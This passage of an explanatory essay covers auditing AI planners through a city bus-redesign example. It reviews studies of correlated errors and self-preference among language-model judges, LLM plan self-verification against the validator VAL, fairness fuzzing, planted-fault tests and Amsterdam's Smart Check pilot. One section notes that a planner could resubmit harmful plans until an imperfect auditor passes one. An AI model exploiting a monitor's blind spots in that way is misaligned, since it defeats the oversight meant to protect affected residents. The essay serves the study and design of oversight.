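With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, m = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding judges hardly helps, because m approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, as n grows, so even a thousand such judges would carry less information than three independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the figure of 0.391 by giving the same questions to nine language models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The questions came from four tests, with 1,000 items from each. In MNLI and SNLI, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the likelier of two explanations. The correct answer in these three tests was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. In RewardBench, the models picked the better of two responses to a request, and the correct answers came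 with the test.

| Test | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent votes. On MNLI, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time instead of 72%. The standard methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of this gap on any of the tests.

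Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. If the judges were independent, the expected number of unanimous errors would be well below one. So even if nine auditors all approve Plan 1, it could still harm district B.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their mistakes. On MNLI, the correlation was only about 0.05 higher for two models from the same company than for two from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

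Comparing panels with the best single judge slightly understates their value, because nobody can tell which judge is best without an answer key. The average MNLI judge was right about 67.5% of the time, so a user who couldn't identify the best one would have gained a few percentage points by using the panel's vote.

What counts as an error is also somewhat uncertain when the answer key is a majority opinion. Nine models could share a sensible reading of an ambiguous sentence that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity probably isn't the main explanation, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

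People share mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three tests with human labels. A panel of residents would therefore be less independent than its size suggests, but probably more independent than a panel of language models.

### Judges that favour similar models

If the planner is a language-model agent, a city might choose a different model as the auditor so that no model checks its own work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using a different model may not be enough.

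They needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Plain agreement won't do, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on a large majority of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects for this. It works on multiple-choice questions, in three steps:

- Observed agreement: on each question, take the probability that each model gives to every option, multiply the two models' figures option by option, and add up the results. Then average over all questions.
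- Chance agreement: if the models give the right answer average probabilities of a and b, and every question has k options, two unrelated models would agree at a rate of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).
- CAPA: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on average, and every question has five options. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.79, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike a simple count of shared failures.

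Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since a good judge resembles other good models, and good models deserve high scores. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct, though on the multiple-choice questions the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

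The study can't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because that would require making a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities, and nobody knows how to do this reliably.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model can misjudge others without favouritism. The study used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right when its own answer contains the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

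An auditor will pass a bad plan if it shares the planner's mistaken belief about, say, how far people will walk to a bus stop. It may also flag a good plan if it is less capable than the planner and can't follow why the plan works.

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers on an exam are more tempting than others.

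Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and size. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. If a city upgrades both its planner and its auditor, each may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the two may have a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes in common.

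Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably poor candidates whom any competent firm would have rejected, so shared errors don't explain the whole 20%. But the result suggests that if several city departments use similar models to decide where to look for harm, and one department overlooks a neighbourhood, the others will probably overlook it too.

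### Forecasts and copies

An auditor's probability of harm is a forecast, so evidence about forecasting is more relevant to a city than exam results. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The outcomes were already known. Each error is the model's probability minus 1 if the event happened, or minus 0 if it didn't. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At the average of 0.77, the formula gives three models the weight of 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro puts it at about 1.3.)

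Because the questions closed between 2019 and 2025, the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged a question as a likely leak if all three models were right and almost certain, and 27% of the questions met this test. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so obvious leaks don't explain the result. The test can't detect an outcome that only one model had learned, but such a leak would tend to make the models' errors less alike.

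A more basic problem is that every model's error depends on the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and answer roughly 50% to every question, with small unrelated variations. Both are about 50 points too low whenever the event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors therefore have a correlation close to 1, although they share a lack of information rather than a false belief. Some of Spiro's 0.77 correlation must come from this, but it's hard to say how much.

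In another respect, the correlation understates the problem, because its calculation first subtracts each model's average error. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If nine auditors all understated every loss by three minutes, and their remaining errors were unrelated, the formula would give them nine effective votes even though their average would still be three minutes too low.

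A city might also build a panel from copies of a single model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, making the ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to about 1.5. The correlation between models from four different families was 0.40, and ten forecasters with that correlation would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. In a separate comparison, giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

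Begin and colleagues also found one cause of the correlation. Developers often finish training a model by using pairs of answers to teach it to produce the kind that raters preferred. The researchers compared versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, from before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Each test used only 50 questions about common misconceptions, a subject on which models that learned from the same internet text are especially likely to make the same mistakes. The comparison is still better evidence of a cause than the other studies offer, because the questions stayed the same.

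Higher correlation doesn't always make a pair of checks worse. The larger Tulu model also became more accurate, as its error rate fell from 32% to 22%. By the joint-miss formula, the share of questions that two copies both get wrong fell from about 20% to 18%. If the correlation had stayed at 0.47, the share would have fallen to about 13%. So two-thirds of the possible improvement was lost because the remaining mistakes overlapped more.

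### Hard cases or shared blind spots

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions how researchers have interpreted such figures. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so the paper partly criticizes his own earlier work.

Models may fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose 80% of equity harms are easy to spot and each of two auditors misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each auditor misses 80% of those. Each auditor then misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20% of all harms. If their misses are independent within each group, both auditors miss the same harm in 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 13% of cases, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. An analyst who allowed only for accuracy would conclude that the auditors share a blind spot, while one who also allowed for difficulty would find no excess agreement.

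Jo and colleagues made this adjustment to the two large sets of exam answers that Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The second half of the paper makes that result less reassuring for a city with two auditors. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so the method infers difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, because any question they all failed counted as hard. As the researchers added models from other companies, which could answer some of those questions, the OpenAI models began to look correlated. The adjustment can therefore hide blind spots that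 all the available models share.

Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement between models. In one of two datasets, they couldn't tell whether the models were really alike. In the other, the models formed clusters that seemed to match their developers, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real similarity. They advise researchers to justify their baseline from theory, use a varied set of models and questions, and report whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

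Kohli adjusted for difficulty and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, or 14% with finer categories. But he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and a sentence that is easy for people could still be hard for every current model. Jo and colleagues' method would attribute the shared failures on such a sentence to difficulty, while Kohli's would not, so the two results are compatible.

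Why both auditors missed the harm makes no immediate difference to district B. Knight and Leveson likewise argued that what matters in operation is that their programs fail on the same input. But the reason affects what the city should do next. If the auditors share a blind spot, a model with different training may find what they missed. If any system would struggle to detect the harm with the available data, the city would do better to spend the money on a passenger survey.

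### What a planner and an auditor can share

None of these studies measured how often a planner and an auditor miss the same equity harms. They used exam questions, sentence labels, job applications, forecasts of world events and a missile-defence exercise. The correlations of 0.39 and 0.77 show that independence is a poor default assumption, but a city can't use them in the formula to calculate the joint miss rate for its bus plans.

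A city could measure how often its own planner and auditor miss the same harms. It would need a set of plans known to be harmful and a record of which ones the planner's own forecasts and the auditor each missed. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. Few cities will have records of 200 harmful plans, so most would probably need test plans with harms added deliberately.

In the meantime, the city can at least list what the two systems have in common. Two organisations with no financial or legal connection can still buy the same software and data, so their systems may make the same mistakes.

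| What they share | How it could hide the harm to district B | What the city could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both use a language model that takes it for granted that most adults can drive | Use a model that has shown different errors in tests |
| Data | Both rely on trip records that omit many journeys from B | Collect separate data, for example by interviewing passengers |
| Objective | The auditor also ranks plans by average minutes saved | Give the auditor a limit on the loss to each district |
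| Tools | Both run a travel model that overestimates how far people will walk to a stop | Use another travel model, or measure how far people walk |

Nearly all the evidence about language models concerns differences between the models themselves, because the researchers gave every model the same question and no separate information. Knight and Leveson's experiment likewise used different programmers, but all 27 programs came from one specification and used the same supplied function for comparing numbers. A mistake in either could have affected every program, however differently the students worked.

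A shared objective is the easiest of these to notice. If the city asks the auditor whether Plan 1 has the best average, the auditor will correctly confirm that it does. Shared tools are harder to spot, because two systems from different suppliers may call the same travel model in the background. Some sharing is necessary, since a check of the planner's arithmetic has to start from the planner's data.

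Shared data can make an audit miss a harm even when the two systems differ in every other way. In the bus example, B's loss under Plan 1 had a mean of 3 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, so the chance of a loss above five minutes was 31%. Suppose the city's trip records come from fare cards. Many residents of B who make long cross-town journeys pay in cash, so the records leave them out and understate B's average loss by 3 minutes. An auditor using these records works with a mean of 0, which puts the threshold (5 − 0) / 4 = 1.25 standard deviations away and lowers the estimated probability of harm to 11%.

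Even if the city lowers its flag level from 25% to 20%, the auditor won't flag the plan. Replacing the auditor's language model won't help, because any model that does the calculation correctly will get 11% from these records. If the city runs nine auditors from nine companies, it will receive nine matching reports, which will look like strong confirmation.

An auditor that used interviews on the cross-town buses could arrive at about 31%. The city wouldn't immediately know which figure was right, but a 20-point difference would give officials a reason to compare the sources and find the missing passengers. The new source must not have the same gap. Smartphone location data could have it, even though it may seem entirely separate from fare-card records, because some of the people who pay in cash may not have smartphones.

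If the city can't afford new data, the auditor can still report how wrong the existing data would have to be to change its verdict. Here, the probability of harm reaches 20% when B's mean loss is about 1.6 minutes. The auditor could therefore report an 11% probability of harm and add that the plan should be flagged if the records understate B's loss by more than 1.6 minutes. A bus driver on the cross-town line may well know whether enough passengers pay in cash to make that plausible.

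## Checks that do not rest on a second opinion

A city can check some claims about a plan without relying on any model's judgment. These checks work even if the planner and the auditor share blind spots, because the results don't depend on either system's assumptions.

### What anyone can recompute

An official with a spreadsheet can add up the drivers' hours in Plan 1, compare its cost with the budget and confirm that no bus is scheduled to be in two places at once. She can also recalculate the average saving of 2.6 minutes from the forecasts for the two districts. Her independence hardly matters for these checks, because she will get the same answers whether she works for the bus agency or a residents' association.

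Researchers in automated planning can check a plan with a program called VAL. In their field, a plan is a list of actions, such as loading a package, driving a truck to another city and unloading. Each action has preconditions (to load the package, the truck must be where the package is) and effects. VAL starts from the initial situation, applies the actions in order, and rejects the plan if a precondition fails or the goal is unmet at the end.

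A program can recompute the objective value too. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) compares the objective value of each valid plan with the lowest possible value. If a plan takes 23 steps and 20 would have been enough, the gap is (23 − 20) / 20, or 15%. The comparison requires a formula for the lowest value, which exists for the puzzles in that study but not for bus networks.

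Checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but a program can check one by going through the links once.

### An alternative plan as a certificate

A certificate is evidence, supplied with a claim, that lets anyone check the claim by simple calculation. For example, a finished colouring that uses three colours certifies that three colours are enough.

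The simplest certificate for equity is an alternative plan. Suppose the auditor claims that the city could avoid harming district B with little reduction in the average time saved, and submits Plan 2 as proof. The city confirms that Plan 2 needs no more buses, drivers or money than Plan 1, then compares the forecasts. Under Plan 2, the average saving falls from 2.6 minutes to 2.4, but district B saves two minutes instead of losing three, so the claim is true if the forecasts are accurate.

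How the auditor found Plan 2 doesn't affect the arithmetic. It would be the same if the auditor were a copy of the planner, or if a resident had sketched the routes by hand.

The condition about forecasts is demanding, although some errors cancel out. If the travel model understates B's journey times by two minutes on every network, the five-minute difference between the plans is unchanged. Overestimating how many people will walk to Plan 2's new stops may make that difference wrong. Plan 2 also removes only B's expected loss. B still has the 4% chance of losing more than five minutes that the auditor calculated earlier.

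Certifying that no better plan exists is harder, because no example can prove it. The planner would need to supply an upper limit on the time saved that anyone can check. Suppose the redesign moves 40 hours of bus service a day, passengers make 100,000 trips a day, and no hour of service can save more than 6,750 passenger-minutes wherever the city puts it. Then no plan can save more than 40 × 6,750 = 270,000 minutes a day, or 2.7 minutes a trip, and Plan 1 is within 0.1 minutes of the best possible average. Someone would still have to justify the figure of 6,750.

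So certificates are more useful for objecting to a plan than for approving one. An auditor that finds a fairer plan can prove that it is fairer, but failing to find one usually doesn't prove that none exists.

No certificate can show that the data are right. If the trip records leave out cash passengers, both plans' results will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. A certificate also can't reveal a group that nobody listed. Plan 2 might cancel the only night bus that hospital cleaners use, and a table with one row for each district wouldn't show it. A certificate can't detect a bad definition of harm either. If residents of B need to reach a hospital within 45 minutes, proof that they save two minutes on an average trip doesn't show that they can.

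### Language models and external plan checkers

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a language model might be a good checker even if it is a poor planner. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this on GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They used 100 problems from each of four tasks: graph colouring; Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24; Blocksworld, which involves restacking blocks into a given arrangement; and Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names.

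In one version, GPT-4 checked its own answer and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a conventional program checked each answer and sent GPT-4 the first error it found.

| Task | First answer correct | Correct with self-checking | Correct with an external checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
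| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. In a separate test of its checking, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. It judged 72% of all the colourings correctly, but a checker that rejected everything would have scored 76%. In Blocksworld, it accepted 64 of 345 faulty plans, which is a more worrying mistake for an auditor than rejecting correct ones.

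The feedback contributed little. Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times without feedback and kept the first answer that the external checker accepted. On every task except Blocksworld, this worked better than giving GPT-4 detailed feedback. Most of the benefit came from having many guesses and a checker that never accepts a wrong one.

These results are now out of date. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better self-checking from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. They told it to go through the plan action by action, check the preconditions and write down the resulting state, which is roughly what VAL does. In Blocksworld with three to five blocks, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model checked each plan five times and took a vote. With VAL as the checker,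 the rate was 91.5%.

The instructions mattered a lot. On puzzles with up to seven blocks, when the researchers removed the rules and asked the model only to verify the plan by reasoning, success rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. Even with the full instructions but no voting, self-checking on this larger set reached 79.5%, compared with 92.7% with VAL. The most common mistake was again accepting a faulty plan.

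Later models are more accurate still. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 correctly judged whether plans from a standard test set were valid 99.6% of the time. GPT-5 also translated each plan into a formal description for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can break a stated rule. This method was right in 95.9% of the cases it decided, but it left 6.9% undecided because the model checker couldn't read the translation.

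The formal route did worse because the model checker examines GPT-5's translation of the plan rather than the plan itself. Some translations passed the check without fully matching the original plan. A city should therefore be wary of a supplier who advertises "formally verified" plans if a language model wrote the formal version.

An accuracy of 99.6% may also be less safe than it sounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) warns that a good average can hide systematic failures, which a system could exploit to get its claims accepted. It requires a limit on the chance of passing a false claim, whatever that system does. Suppose an auditor passes 0.4% of harmful plans, and the planner submits new ones until one gets through. If the auditor's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 250 harmful plans gets through is 1 − 0.996^250, or 63%. VAL doesn't have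 this weakness, since an invalid plan stays invalid however often the planner tries.

Language models have become strong planners, at least on puzzles with exact rules. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new problems, while the best conventional planner solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Corrêa and colleagues still checked every plan with the plan validator VAL, because a language model can't guarantee that its plans are valid. Longer plans are harder for people to check by eye, so validators may become more useful as planners improve.

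Whether a language model could replace VAL depends partly on the type of planning problem. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) studies transformers, the design behind current language models. It proves that for some types of problem, they can learn to check longer plans than those they trained on, and that for others we shouldn't expect them to.

External checkers have limits too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that current verifiers can check plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded settings, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended settings such as web navigation. VAL can handle hundreds of steps because the puzzles have complete rules. Only parts of a bus network have complete rules. A program can check that every driver gets a break, but nobody has a list of everything that could happen to a passenger in district B.

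### Pass criteria fixed in advance

Even without complete rules, a tester can write down what will count as a failure before seeing any results. Vasconcelos and Canedo's *A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models*, presented in August 2026, does this for language models. Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to see where it fails.

In one test, a model is asked the same question about two people who differ only in gender, ethnicity or age. A program then measures how similar the two answers are in meaning and how much they differ in tone, with no person or language model judging them. The model fails if similarity is below 0.80 or the difference in tone is above 0.30.

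The researchers ran 8,880 cases in Brazilian Portuguese on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models failed 32.7% of the cases, and the failure rate varied widely between tests.

| What counted as a problem | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Answers differ when a protected attribute changes | 79% |
| Answers differ when an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, changes | 70% |
| Some users get less help than others with the same needs | 55% |
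| The model handles an appeal badly or gives in to pressure | 31% |
| Explanations are poor or inconsistent | 13% |
| Answers are less accurate for some regional or cultural groups | 12% |

The 79% should be treated with caution. Vasconcelos and Canedo adapted the 0.80 limit from an American rule on hiring, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another group's. There is no obvious reason to use the same number for the similarity of two texts. The median similarity in this test was 0.804, so nearly half the pairs fell below the limit, and many of them would have passed if it had been slightly lower. Vasconcelos and Canedo think the failures mostly reflect real differences in treatment but acknowledge they haven't proved it. No human reviewers checked the verdicts.

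The result for irrelevant details is more convincing. In 478 cases, about 44% of that test, the model's decision itself changed, for example on a loan or a job application. But hosted language models can give different answers to the same question. A city that copied this test should also repeat some questions unchanged to find out how many decisions flip by chance.

Fixed criteria make a verdict repeatable and easier to challenge, but they don't make it correct. Vasconcelos and Canedo store the raw answers, so a critic who prefers a limit of 0.70 can apply it without running the models again. One step still relies on a model, because the similarity scores come from SBERT, a neural network that turns text into numbers. But SBERT stays fixed, so the same two texts always get the same score.

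The tests cover six of the eleven ethical risks that the researchers collected from earlier work. The researchers left out two because nobody can define the right answer objectively, two because they depend on the organisation that runs the model, and one because it depends on how users perceive an explanation. The omitted risks include the reinforcement of existing social inequalities, which is the closest of the eleven to what Plan 1 does to district B. An auditor can test for the harm to district B only because the city has chosen a threshold and a baseline.

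The city could use the same idea on the auditor. It could submit Plan 1 twice, the second time with the districts renamed or listed in a different order. The auditor's probability of harm should stay the same, and the city can check this without knowing the right probability.

### Planting harms to test the auditor

To find out how many harms an auditor misses, the city needs plans whose harms it already knows. A planted fault is a harm that someone deliberately builds into a test plan, for example by halving the buses on a route that mainly serves district B.

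Suppose the city prepares 120 plans and plants a harm in 60 of them. The auditor flags 48 of the 60 harmful plans, so its detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. It also flags 9 of the 60 clean plans, a false-alarm rate of 15%.

In this test, 48 of the 57 flags were correct, or 84%. But half the test plans were harmful, presumably far more than in real life. If only 10% of real plans were harmful, then out of 1,000 plans the auditor would flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 135 (15%) of the 900 harmless ones. Only 80 of those 215 flags would be correct, or 37%.

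| Share of real plans that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct | Share of unflagged plans that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 9% |
| 50% | 84% | 19% |

Flags that are right 37% of the time are still useful, because officials who review the 215 flagged plans will find 80 of the 100 harmful ones without reading the other 785. But an official who expects flags to be right 84% of the time will soon conclude that the auditor is broken, and may stop reading its flags.

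When harmful plans are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching more harmful plans does. If the auditor in this example detected every harmful plan, that share would rise only from 37% to 43%. If it kept its 80% detection rate but raised false alarms on only 5% of clean plans, the share would rise to 64%. The false-alarm rate is also a rough estimate. It is based on 60 clean plans, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, so the true share of correct flags could easily be anywhere from 27% to 60%.

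The larger uncertainty is whether planted harms resemble real ones. People can plant only the harms they think of, and they tend to think of obvious ones. Suppose the 60 planted harms were 40 obvious route closures and 20 subtle harms, such as missed connections, and the auditor found 38 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. Its overall detection rate is 80%. If three-quarters of real harms are subtle, its detection rate on real plans will be about 61%.

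This matters most if the city uses the test to estimate how many harms remain. If the auditor finds 80% of planted harms and has found 12 real ones, the city would naturally estimate that there are 12 / 0.8 = 15 real harms, with three still to find. But the test doesn't measure what share of the real harms the auditor finds. If it finds only half, there are 24 and it has missed 12.

The city can make the test more realistic by rebuilding old plans that turned out badly, or by asking bus drivers and residents of district B, rather than the people who built the auditor, to invent the harms. It should report the results for each type of harm separately. Some harms should go into the data instead of the plan. For example, the tester could delete passengers who paid cash from a complete set of records and see whether the auditor notices the gap. An auditor that only reads route maps and forecasts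 will probably fail this test.

"Clean" plans also need checking, because the tester knows only that she didn't add a harm, and the original plan may already have contained one. Someone should check whether the nine false alarms identified real harms before counting them against the auditor.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The last check is to see what happens when people use the system. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which ones staff should investigate. It scored individuals rather than making plans, so it is only a partial guide to auditing a bus network. But few cities have tested a system so thoroughly before launch and then let outsiders examine the results.

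According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in each group.

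The city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. These figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis based on the city's code and on results that the city calculated for the reporters.

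By a different definition of fairness, the same model was unfair to Dutch applicants. When it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a non-Dutch applicant. The two definitions can give opposite results because the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and only 35% of Dutch ones.

The city corrected the first problem by reweighting the past cases used in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants, and it did the reverse among the rest. On the earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. In its entry in a public register of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost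 all sensitive characteristics.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register.) This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing them.

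Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Chance may account for some of it. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men, a rate 22% higher among 800 women would be about 18.3%. That difference of 3.3 points would be within the margin of error of about 3.6 points. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excessive flagging to a score limit that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Testing an auditor on a set of plans in which half are harmful creates the same problem.

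In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted to test for about another year but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city went back to using caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The pilot showed how the corrected model behaved on new applicants, which earlier tests could not do. However, the outcomes depended partly on judgment, because investigators decided whether an application had deserved investigation, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Minutes lost on a bus are easier to measure, but a bus redesign produces only one result, while Smart Check produced hundreds within months.

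The tests also shared the weakness of certificates, because they covered only the groups on the city's list. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tested for. No test result could have satisfied the city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients. In 2022 the council had asked the city to abandon the experiment because it considered the model a disproportionate intrusion when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

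### Who audits the auditor?

If a planner needs an auditor, the auditor presumably needs one too, and so does the auditor's auditor. Science has a related problem called the experimenter's regress, which Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch popularised. Scientists can tell that a new instrument works if it gives the right result, but they may need a working instrument to find out what the right result is.

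*Golem.AI*, an essay on AI decision systems, argues that a model trained on human decisions has a similar problem. The model's developers test it against human decisions, which may be wrong. If they want it to improve on people, they have nothing to test it against. Smart Check fits this description fairly well, since the city trained and tested it on investigators' judgments.

The objection is strong against a chain of language models that all give opinions, but weaker against the checks in this section, because a checker can be simpler than the system it checks. For example, the program that checks a graph colouring is a single loop that a programmer can read in a minute, so no third system is needed to audit it.

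But a simple, reliable checker can still get the wrong inputs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) traces every failure it collected to what the verdict rested on, not to the judge. One verifier got all 42 of its test cases right, but in use, the language model it was supposed to check chose which sub-problems to send it and sent the wrong ones. For the same reason, the city shouldn't let the planner choose which groups or alternative plans the auditor sees.

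For each check, the chain ends somewhere different:

| Check | What ends the chain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the plan | Arithmetic that anyone can repeat | Whether the forecasts and data are right |
| An alternative plan | A worked example that anyone can compare with Plan 1 | Whether both forecasts hold, and who is missing from them |
| An external plan checker | Explicit rules and a short program | Whether the rules describe the real world |
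| Fixed pass criteria | A limit written down before the test | Whether it was the right limit |
| Planted faults | The tester knows what she planted | Whether real harms are similar |
| Observed outcomes | Measurements of what happened | What would have happened under another plan, and what counts as harm |

Some of the open questions need more evidence, which the city can gather. It can interview passengers on the cross-town line to check the forecasts, and compare its planted harms with complaints made after the next redesign to check whether they are realistic.

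The city can't settle whether five minutes is the right threshold by gathering more evidence, and a resident of district B who rejects the threshold has not made an error that a better auditor could find. According to *Golem.AI*, scientists get out of their regress through debate and provisional agreement, and decisions about AI systems need public scrutiny and democratic oversight for the same reason.

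## Who runs the audit, what it may see and who acts on it

Suppose the bus agency buys its planner and its auditor from different companies. The auditor flags nothing in Plan 1, and the agency announces that an independent AI system has checked the plan. The two systems may have nothing in common, but the agency still chose the criteria, supplied the data and decided what to publish.

Any of these choices can produce a report that flags no harm, without anyone falsifying a number. If the agency sets the threshold at eight minutes instead of five, the probability of harm to district B falls from 31% to 11%, below the 25% level at which the auditor flags a plan. If the agency keeps the five-minute threshold but supplies fare-card records that leave out cash passengers, the auditor also gets 11%. And if the auditor does flag the plan, the agency can withhold the report.

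Selective publication can mislead people even when every auditor is fairly good. Suppose five auditors each miss 20% of harmful plans, and their misses are independent. If the agency runs all five on a harmful plan and publishes only the most favourable report, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one auditor clears the plan. A resident who sees that report will think the chance of a miss was 20%. The city could prevent this by making the agency register every audit before it starts and publish every result.

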